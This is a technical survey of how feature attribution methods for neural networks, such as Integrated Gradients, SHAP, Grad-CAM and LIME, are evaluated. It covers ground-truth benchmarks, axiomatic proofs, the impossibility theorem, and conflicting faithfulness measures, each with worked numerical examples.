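Zhang and colleagues set every weight in their networks by hand. Their main network takes an image of coloured patches on a plain background and outputs the colour that covers the most pixels. To detect the number 5, it computes ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5), which is 1 for whole numbers above 4 and 0 for the rest. It then subtracts ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6), which is 1 for whole numbers above 5, so the result is 1 only when x is 5. Three of these detectors recognise the red, green and blue values of one colour, and later layers count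 the matching pixels. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. The correct attribution map is known exactly, because each pixel in a patch affects the result equally and the background has no effect.

The team gave each map an F₁ score, which combined how much of its attribution was correct with how much of the correct area it covered. The pass mark was 0.5. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), though most people could hardly tell the two colours apart. Occlusion also needed the true background to pass. LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. Grad-CAM passed when the team looked only for pixels that raised the model's score and allowed for the coarseness of its maps.

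Integrated Gradients succeeds with the true baseline partly because it always gives a score of zero to pixels that match the baseline. Its failure with a black baseline is a more useful result, because many applications use black by default and nobody knows the true baseline for a photograph.

The team also used the network to check the tests from earlier years. They ranked the attribution methods by their agreement with the correct map, and again by insertion, deletion and sensitivity-n. They did this for two versions of the network, one of which reacted unpredictably to colours it was not designed for, as a trained network might. The table gives the rank correlation with the correct order:

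| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts unpredictably to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is direct evidence for the old objection that altered images can spoil a deletion test, at least in this network. It also suggests that the insertion and deletion tests have other problems, since their correlations were well below 1 even without strange images.

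### Logic problems

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained their networks but made the tasks so small that they could list every possible input. Their 21 data sets consist of logical formulas built from AND, OR and XOR ("exactly one"), plus some inputs that have no effect on the answer. An attribution method should rank the inputs needed for the answer above the irrelevant ones. For the formula "A or B", with an irrelevant input C, this means:

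| A | B | Answer | What must rank above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | A or B (one is enough) |
| true | false | true | A |
| false | true | true | B |
| false | false | false | both |

The first row allows for redundancy, which had caused trouble for ROAR. If either input is enough, a map that highlights only one passes the test. The test also uses irrelevant inputs as the reference, rather than assuming that a score of zero means "unimportant", because many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero.

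The researchers tested 14 methods on small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers, training 404,880 networks. In an earlier study with the same framework, Schwenke and Atzmueller had found that no method captured all the necessary information in every situation. For the new study, they treated negative scores in whichever of three ways suited each method best, so a poor choice of treatment can't explain a method's failures. Integrated Gradients, for example, did best when the signs of its scores were removed.

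### Computer-generated scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a task in which the right object depends on a question. Each computer-generated picture shows three to ten simple solids, such as cubes and spheres, on a plain grey surface, and the network answers a question about them. Asking about the colour of the cube and then the colour of the sphere should produce different attribution maps for the same picture.

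The benchmark has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting or comparing. The program that generated each question also identifies the pixels of the objects needed to answer it. Arras and colleagues measure what fraction of the attribution, and what fraction of the highest-ranked pixels, falls on those objects. An attribution map can get a perfect score without covering the whole object, since a network may need only part of it. The tests involve neither altering the images nor retraining the network. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, and their results sometimes contradicted earlier comparisons, which they considered less reliable.

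The answer key still assumes that the network uses only the object it is asked about. The plain surface rules out clues from the background, but the network can still use other objects. To find "the large cube", for example, it may have to compare that cube with a smaller one, and attribution to the smaller cube would then be faithful.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) lets testers delete parts of an image that are meaningful to people. It contains 50,500 computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. A tester can remove the beak and show what was behind it instead of covering it with a grey square, which avoids the false edges and arbitrary infills of an ordinary deletion test. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into another species. But a bird without a beak is still an unusual input for a network trained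 only on complete birds.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) brings some of this control to classifiers of real photographs. It removes one part of an image at a time, keeps the altered images within what the model has been prepared for, and compares the effects with the attributions. The correct answer is the measured effect rather than something the experimenters planted. The benchmark ranks 23 methods and can also compare models fairly, which most deletion tests can't. Models designed to be explainable did much better than standard ones. Some design choices improved the attributions of many methods, though they often made the models less accurate.

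### Where the benchmarks agree

The benchmark results are most consistent on the methods' failures. None of the five methods Zhou tested reliably found the planted features, and none of the methods in Schwenke and Atzmueller's earlier study handled every logic problem. Multiplying by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, caused problems in both BAM and AttributionLab, as it had in the randomisation tests.

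The rankings, on the other hand, change from one benchmark to another:

| Method | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | all three BAM comparisons; ordinary grids | disconnected photographs of the same class |
| Gradient | two BAM comparisons; disconnected photographs | BAM's comparison of two networks; ordinary grids |
| Integrated Gradients | disconnected photographs; hand-built network with the true baseline | BAM's dog that makes no difference; hand-built network with a black baseline |
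| Guided backpropagation | disconnected photographs | networks that relied on the dog to different degrees |

In another reversal, Integrated Gradients could outperform Grad-CAM and its relatives on the 2024 benchmark. The signs of the scores also mattered more there than researchers had assumed, whereas Integrated Gradients did best on the logic problems when the signs were ignored. These results are compatible because the logic problems test whether an input is needed at all, and a strongly negative score can correctly indicate that it is. The sign matters when a test measures how far an output falls after something is removed, because it gives the direction of the effect.

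Much of the variation has similar causes. Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit tests of which object matters, but its averaging fails when two copies of the object have different effects. Methods that work pixel by pixel handle the second case better and the first worse. The overall winner would therefore depend mostly on which of these situations the benchmark contained.

### Whether the results transfer

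One objection to these benchmarks is that pasted dogs and coloured patches are unlike anything a classifier has to process in real use. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current evaluations may not carry over to real situations. It proposes a collection of data sets with planted decoys and deliberately faulty models, so that researchers would at least not depend on a single artificial case.

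Yang and Kim reply that an artificial test is easy, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder tests too, though passing it doesn't guarantee correct attributions on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues put the same idea in logical form. A single network on which a method fails is enough to refute the claim that the method is faithful for every network of that kind.

The logical version is sound, but it depends on the artificial network being of the right kind. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to resemble ordinary image classifiers in size and structure, but admit that it doesn't fully behave like a trained one. Each of its colour detectors responds to exactly one of almost 17 million colours, and trained networks rarely have such sharp boundaries. They didn't test any transformers. Yang and Kim's version isn't always true either, because an artificial test can be hard in a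 way that never arises in practice. Grad-CAM's mistake with the two butterflies requires a network that can detect only one of them. An ordinary classifier that detects both might use both, and the same map would then be correct.

When the cause of a failure is known, it is easier to tell whether the failure will also occur with another network or data set. Researchers can check whether their own network averages over two copies of an object, or whether black is a sensible baseline for their images. They can't do a similar check if all they have is a ranking of methods from an artificial data set.

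Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before relying on it to inspect a real model. Developers would plant a known feature in their own data, train a model that has to use it, and check whether the method finds it. This brings the test closer to real use, because it involves the developer's own images and architecture. The hospital could do this with its own X-rays and a watermark. It would have to try other features as well, since in Zhou's experiments success with watermarks did little to predict success with blurring or a shift in colour.

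## From 2020: what the axioms do not guarantee

A benchmark tests an attribution method on particular networks, while a proof covers every network that meets its assumptions. From about 2020, researchers examined the choices the axioms leave to the user, found gaps in some proofs, and asked what a person can learn about a model from scores that satisfy the axioms.

### Black pixels and black baselines

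Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness whatever baseline the user chooses, but a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero. This is a problem with the usual baseline, a black image. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn give the example of a network identifying a blackbird, whose black feathers score zero even though they may be the best evidence in the photograph.

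A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels. One remedy, from a tutorial for the software library TensorFlow, is to average the results for a black and a white baseline. In a linear model, this only moves the problem to another colour. For a pixel with a weight of 1 and a brightness from 0 to 1, the scores are:

| Baseline | Black pixel (0) | Grey pixel (0.5) | White pixel (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
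| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the two | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In a deep network, the gradients along the two paths differ, so the scores for grey pixels need not cancel exactly.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee treat the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting the user has to choose. They tried blurred images, Gaussian noise and uniform noise, among others, for image classifiers, and discuss the different assumptions each choice makes about what a missing feature looks like. A blurred copy of the photograph, for example, keeps its broad areas of colour. Feathers in the middle of a large black patch look almost the same after blurring, so they again score close to zero.

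Other researchers use many training images as baselines and average the scores, because a plain black or white image is out of distribution. The averaged scores add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the average output for the training images. This comparison is clear, but it is different from comparing the photograph with a black image.

### Several Shapley values for one prediction

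SHAP leaves a similar choice open, because its payoffs depend on what replaces a missing feature. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi compared several definitions of the payoffs that researchers had used. The Shapley formula is the same for every definition, but the resulting scores can be very different, so Sundararajan and Najmi argued that the formula's uniqueness is no reason to prefer any of the definitions.

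Suppose a model approves loans by income alone. Income and postcode are each coded as 0 or 1, they always match in the data, and half the people have 1 for both. For an applicant with 1 for both, the scores are:

| What replaces a missing feature | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Values from people who match the applicant on the known features | ¼ | ¼ |
| Values from people chosen at random | ½ | 0 |
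| A baseline of 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first row uses the conditional definition, which Lundberg and Lee gave for SHAP. The model never uses the postcode, but the postcode gets half the credit because it reveals the income. Someone checking the model for discrimination could wrongly conclude that it uses postcodes. The postcode's score is consistent with the Shapley axioms. They require a score of zero for a feature that never changes the payoff, and under the conditional definition the postcode does change it.

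Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional definition also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Scoring against a baseline gave those seven features zero.

The conditional definition also gives uninformative scores when data are sparse. If none of a patient's measurements occurs in anyone else's record, any one of them is enough to identify the patient. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the user then has to decide how similar the values must be.

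The conditional definition still has the advantage of keeping the inputs realistic. The other two can combine a high income with a postcode where nobody earns that much, so their scores can depend on the model's output for a person who doesn't exist. Sarpong and Commey note that the first two definitions agree only when the features are independent. When they aren't, the user has to decide whether a score should measure the information a feature carries or how the model uses that feature.

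Sundararajan and Najmi also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, which had treated symmetry as redundant. A method that always switches features on in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, and credits each with the change it causes, satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. For the product x₁·x₂·x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the output stays at 0 until the last switch, so this method gives x₃ all the credit, whereas the Shapley values are ⅓ each. The theorem therefore needs symmetry as a separate axiom.

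DeepSHAP, the fast version for neural networks, applies the Shapley formula layer by layer, so its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. For the product of x₁, x₂ and x₃, the scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃).

### Are Shapley values a measure of importance?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued that the mathematical properties of Shapley values may not match what we expect from an explanation, and that the game-theory problem these values solve doesn't fit what people use them for. They advised against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

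When Lundberg and Lee's participants divided prize money among three men, their answers agreed with Shapley values. But the Shapley value was designed to divide money. A person who has been refused a loan usually wants to know something else, such as what to change.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "relevant". Suppose an alarm sounds if a smoke detector or a heat detector goes off, and each does so half the time, independently. The smoke detector has gone off and the heat detector hasn't. The smoke reading guarantees the alarm by itself, so the heat reading is irrelevant in a strict logical sense. But the heat reading's Shapley value is −⅛, and the smoke reading's is ⅜. The heat reading's value is negative because it lowers the probability of an alarm from ¾ to ½ when the smoke reading is unknown.

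*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and relevant ones can have zero values, sometimes both for the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the objection to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. In the alarm example, −⅛ sensibly measures how the heat reading changes one's expectations, and it misleads only someone who takes a nonzero score to mean that the alarm needed that reading.

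### Repairing the uniqueness proofs

The claim that only path methods satisfy Completeness, Linearity, Dummy and Implementation Invariance rested on Friedman's theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and methods that Friedman's theorem had excluded can then satisfy the axioms too.

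For example, a path for the product x₁·x₂ can overshoot on its way from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It raises x₁ to 2, then raises x₂ to 1, and then lowers x₁ back to 1. The output stays at 0, rises to 2, and then falls to 1, so x₁ gets a score of −1 and x₂ gets 2. A method that uses such paths satisfies all four axioms, but it gives x₁ a negative score even though raising x₁ doesn't lower the product anywhere on this path.

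Lundstrom and colleagues ruled this out with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. They proved that, for smooth models, a method satisfies this axiom, Completeness, Linearity and Dummy if and only if it is an average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Their proof adds a steep linear function to the model so that its output never falls and Friedman's theorem applies, then uses Linearity to subtract the added function's scores. They extended the result to ReLU networks under a technical condition.

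Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas (2021) found a separate gap in the argument that symmetry selects the straight line. Because the symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal values, a method for two features could satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and raising x₁ first in all others. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), this method would give all the credit to x₂, while Integrated Gradients would give it all to x₁.

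In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when the units change. Measuring x₂ in units three times as large turns the input (1, 3) into (1, 1). Symmetry requires the path to (1, 1) to be straight, so the path to (1, 3) must also be straight.

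They found other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One includes proportionality, which requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's credit is proportional to its size. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives the features 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values give them 170 and 46. Another set specifies how to divide credit for a product of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, while Shapley values give it half.

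These proofs justify choosing Integrated Gradients only if there is a reason to want the extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the features of a model, and they doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what can be learned from attribution scores about a model's behaviour near a particular input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval, and a hospital whether changing a watermark would change a diagnosis. They proved that methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at such questions.

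One feature is enough to see why. Completeness then fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the slope at x. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, compare these models:

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Score | Effect of raising x slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| max(x − 1, 3 − 2x) | 3 | 1 | −2 | output rises |

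The third model could describe a plant's growth after x litres of water. Two litres are better than none, so water gets a positive score, even though two litres is already too much. The first and last models are identical near x = 2, but their scores have opposite signs because the models differ at the baseline.

The theorem extends this to many features under three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
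- The feature can vary within an interval around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that interval.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

For any two kinds of behaviour near the input, one can then construct two models that behave in those two ways but have the same score for the feature. Suppose a user applies some rule to the score to decide whether the output rises or falls. The rule must treat both models alike. If it answers "rises" 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time about the rising model and 30% of the time about the falling one. In the terms of statistical testing,

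specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's success rates on the hardest model of each kind. Ignoring the model and guessing at random achieves the same trade-off.

The gradient doesn't have this problem when the changes are small enough. It correctly identifies the rising, flat and falling models in the table, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always shows whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, though it may fail for larger ones. Shrinking the interval doesn't fix the problem for SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because their scores still depend on the distant baseline.

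### From the hardest case to trained networks

A guarantee that fails on the hardest model might still hold on most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over simple functions of the form axⁿ − x. One example is ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope is 2a − 1, and completeness makes the score 0.36a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution.

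They also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature increased the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it.

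SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average.

These results make it harder to argue that the theorem matters only for contrived functions. The image experiments are less informative about how people use saliency maps, because they tested individual pixels, while viewers usually look at whole regions.

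### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L per unit change in a feature, and someone wants to know whether changing that feature by up to δ can change the output by ε. They try n random values within δ of the feature's original value and report a dependence if any of them changes the output.

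This test never gives a false alarm, because a feature with no effect can't change the output. It can miss a real effect, but an effect can't be too narrow. A peak of height ε inside the interval must be at least 2ε/L wide, since the output needs room to rise and fall again. Each random value therefore has a chance of at least 2ε/(Lδ) of landing on it, and the probability of finding it is at least

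1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, each try has a 0.4 chance of finding the effect, so five tries find it 92% of the time. For ten features that can vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so for a whole photograph this test is useful only after someone has chosen a few pixels or changes to examine.

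### The case for keeping the axioms

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem describes what users can't infer from their scores as a result. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem also concerns particular questions. In the earlier example of the bond and the start-up, the accountant asked where the money came from and the investor asked what one more dollar would add. For the plant, a score of 1 is the correct answer to the accountant's kind of question, because two litres of water added 1 to the predicted growth compared with none. The gardener can't also use that score to decide whether to add more water.

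People do use scores to answer both questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem may not strictly apply there, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or drops it. But a Shapley value of zero can hide an effect. If a rule helps by 5 points when it is added first and harms by 5 when it is added after another rule, its average contribution is zero.

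Sarpong and Commey defend axioms on the ground that proofs hold for every model and data set, which is a good reason to use axioms to rule out defects. For the choices that axioms leave open, such as the baseline or the meaning of a missing feature, they propose a ten-item checklist that researchers would complete whenever they publish attributions. The checklist wouldn't make a black baseline suitable for an image of a blackbird, but readers could at least see that the researchers had used one.

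### Building attributions from rectangles

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They show that any method satisfying Completeness, Linearity and Dummy gives scores of the form

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + remainder

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and x₀ is any chosen point. For a linear model, the remainder is zero and every such method gives the same scores. For other smooth models, they bound its size by L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M measures the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how fast the method's scores can change as the model changes.

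They suggest that problems with gradient times input, such as its resemblance to edge detection, may therefore affect all these methods. This argument is plausible for nearly linear models but weak for deep ReLU networks. As a smooth approximation gets closer to the corner of a ReLU, M grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. For example, for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient times input gives 0, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1.

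They keep only the Linearity axiom and start from models so simple that one can decide their attributions directly. With two features between 0 and 1, the simplest model outputs 1 if the input lies inside a given rectangle and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 gets credit if its value lies within the rectangle's range for that feature. The credit equals the length of the rectangle's side along feature 2, because the condition on feature 1 matters more when almost any value of feature 2 would fall within the rectangle's range.

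A sum of many small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's output there, can approximate any continuous model. Adding up their attributions gives, in the limit,

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy

Each feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. Statisticians call this quantity partial dependence. Different starting attributions for the rectangles lead to other existing methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also derive formulas for deep ReLU networks.

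The approach makes its assumptions easy to inspect, but its simplest version lacks properties that many users would want. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at the input (1, 1), the scores are 1 and ½. Feature 2 gets a nonzero score although the model ignores it, and the scores add up to more than the output. A user could avoid this by choosing a different rule for the rectangles, but would then have to justify that rule, much as the user of an axiomatic method has to justify its axioms.

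## From 2020: measures of faithfulness that disagree

By 2020, researchers could choose from many measures of faithfulness, most of them variants of the deletion test. The choice of measure affected which attribution method scored best, so some researchers began to test the measures themselves.

Zhang and colleagues later did this with a hand-built network whose correct attribution map they knew. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network, so Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed a weaker check from psychological testing in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilos is reliable but not valid. If the scale instead gives a different weight every time, its owner can tell it isn't valid without knowing their true weight.

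### Whether a measure gives consistent results

Tomsett and colleagues checked consistency in three ways:

- Between images: does the measure rank the attribution methods in the same order on every image?
- Between methods: does an image with a high score for one method also have high scores for the others?
- Between measures: do two measures give similar scores to the same maps?

An average over many images can hide a failure of the first check. Suppose a deletion measure gives these scores, where higher is better:

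| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Method B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Method A has the better average, but B has the better map for two of the three photos. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's α to detect this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. In this example, a method's rank differs between two randomly picked photos two-thirds of the time. The six ranks include three firsts and three seconds, so two ranks drawn at random differ three-fifths of the time. That makes α = 1 − (2/3)/(3/5) = −0.11. The average might still help someone choose a method for thousands of photos, but it is little help in deciding whether a doctor should trust the map for one scan.

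They ran the checks on a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy, using four attribution methods and an edge detector. They tested the AOPC, removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first. They also tested a measure that alters 100 pixels one at a time and correlates the pixels' attributions with the resulting falls in the score. For each measure, they replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

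The scores varied a lot between images and depended on details such as the replacement colour. The measures also didn't seem to capture the same notion of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result more bluntly, saying that the method one measure ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest. The experiment covered only one small network, but it shows that a published ranking can depend on details that papers often leave unexplained.

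*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopted the checks for consistency between images and between methods. The check between methods is open to question, because a measure can pass it by measuring how fragile a photo is. If the photo's class score collapses after any damage, every method will get a high deletion score on it, and the measure will look consistent between methods.

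### Whether a meaningless map scores badly

A more direct test includes maps that do not depend on the model. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 measures to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random noise, the output of an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

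They compared the measures by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Twelve kinds of map make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.82 means two measures agree on about 60 of them.

| Measures compared | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures of a map's simplicity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
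| Two measures of stability under small changes to the image | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Changing the weights and changing the class | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Two correlations between attributions and falls in the score | 0.82 | 0.73 | not significant |

The last row shows two of the six faithfulness measures. No pair of the six was significantly correlated on all three combinations of network and data.

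Agreement between the measures also depended on the baseline, the colour used for missing pixels. One measure, monotonicity, adds pixels in increasing order of attribution and checks whether the class probability keeps rising. Its τ with the pixel-by-pixel deletion test was −0.67 with a white baseline, a fairly strong relationship, but −0.01 with random values from the image's own range. The deletion test's rankings under two different baselines sometimes had a τ below 0.2, whereas the τ stayed above 0.85 for a version that removed whole patches.

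The random dummy map scored well when Stassin and colleagues randomised the network, as Binder and colleagues' criticism of that test would suggest. The blob, another dummy map, scored best on two measures of stability because it never changes. Both results follow from how the measures are defined, and they are a good reason not to use either kind of measure alone.

A faithfulness measure should rank all three dummies near the bottom, but none did so for every network and data set. Both versions of the deletion test ranked the random map highly with ResNet-50. Monotonicity ranked the blob best on one data set and worst on another.

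The blob's success may be legitimate, because the object is often in the middle of a photograph, and a blob could cover more of the useful pixels than a poor attribution does. The random map's success is harder to justify. It may score well because replacing scattered pixels does damage wherever they are. Stassin and colleagues observed that gradient-based methods, which also highlight scattered pixels, usually beat all other methods on these measures. They suggested using the measures only to compare methods that produce similar kinds of map.

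### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual deletion measures come from a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. It combines seven data sets, including film reviews and reports of medical trials, in which people have marked a rationale, the words or sentences that support the right answer. Agreement with these marks shows whether an explanation is plausible. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues compared the model's output on the full text with its output on parts of it. If m is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, x is the full text and r is the part that the explanation selects, then

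comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model needed the selected words, and low sufficiency, meaning those words are almost enough by themselves. If a method scores every word, testers can select the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words in turn and average the results.

The two measures can prefer different explanations. Suppose a classifier reads the review "Enjoyable, not bad" and gives these probabilities that it is positive:

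| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Enjoyable, not bad | 0.90 |
| Enjoyable, bad | 0.40 |
| Enjoyable, not | 0.80 |
| not bad | 0.70 |
| Enjoyable | 0.85 |
| not | 0.50 |
| no words | 0.50 |

One explanation selects "enjoyable" and another selects "not":

| Selected word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| enjoyable | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
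| not | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness scores "not" higher because removing it leaves an unqualified "bad" in the review, while sufficiency scores "enjoyable" higher because that word alone strongly supports the prediction. Both explanations are true of this classifier. DeYoung and colleagues didn't claim that their measures were the best available, and they asked readers to treat the benchmark's leaderboard as a table of results in which no measure has priority.

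### Infidelity and built-in winners

Yeh and colleagues proposed another measure, infidelity, in 2019. It treats the attributions as a prediction of how the output will change and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a change to the input, and the tester chooses which changes to include. Lower values are better.

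Each word in the review can be coded as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is missing. Deleting one word at a time lowers the probability by 0.20 for "enjoyable", 0.50 for "not" and 0.10 for "bad". Occlusion's scores are exactly these drops, so its infidelity is zero for these deletions.

Deleting all three words at once lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.50, but occlusion's scores add up to 0.80, so its infidelity is (0.80 − 0.40)² = 0.16. A method that gave "bad" a score of 0.40 and the other words zero would have an infidelity of zero. With this choice of I, infidelity only tests completeness. Sarpong and Commey point out that some researchers use completeness as a measure of faithfulness, and that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially while others are penalized. Such a test therefore can't fairly compare Integrated Gradients with occlusion.

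The size of the change matters too. For a single feature, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is

φ = average of I·[f(x) − f(x − I)] / average of I²

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, tiny changes to the input leave the output the same, so if the test uses only tiny changes, the best attribution is 0, which is the gradient. If the test always lowers x by 2, the output falls by 1, and the best attribution is 2 × 1 / 4 = ½ per unit of x. Multiplying by the two units gives 1, which is the Integrated Gradients attribution. As with the infill in a deletion test, the tester's choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

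### Why the measures conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. Their example model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Adding a feature never lowers the output, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual function. For infidelity they remove one feature at a time, and for the other two measures they select the two features with the highest attributions.

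| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list of attributions is best on one measure. The first list correctly gives the effect of removing each feature separately. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so the first list's sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three.

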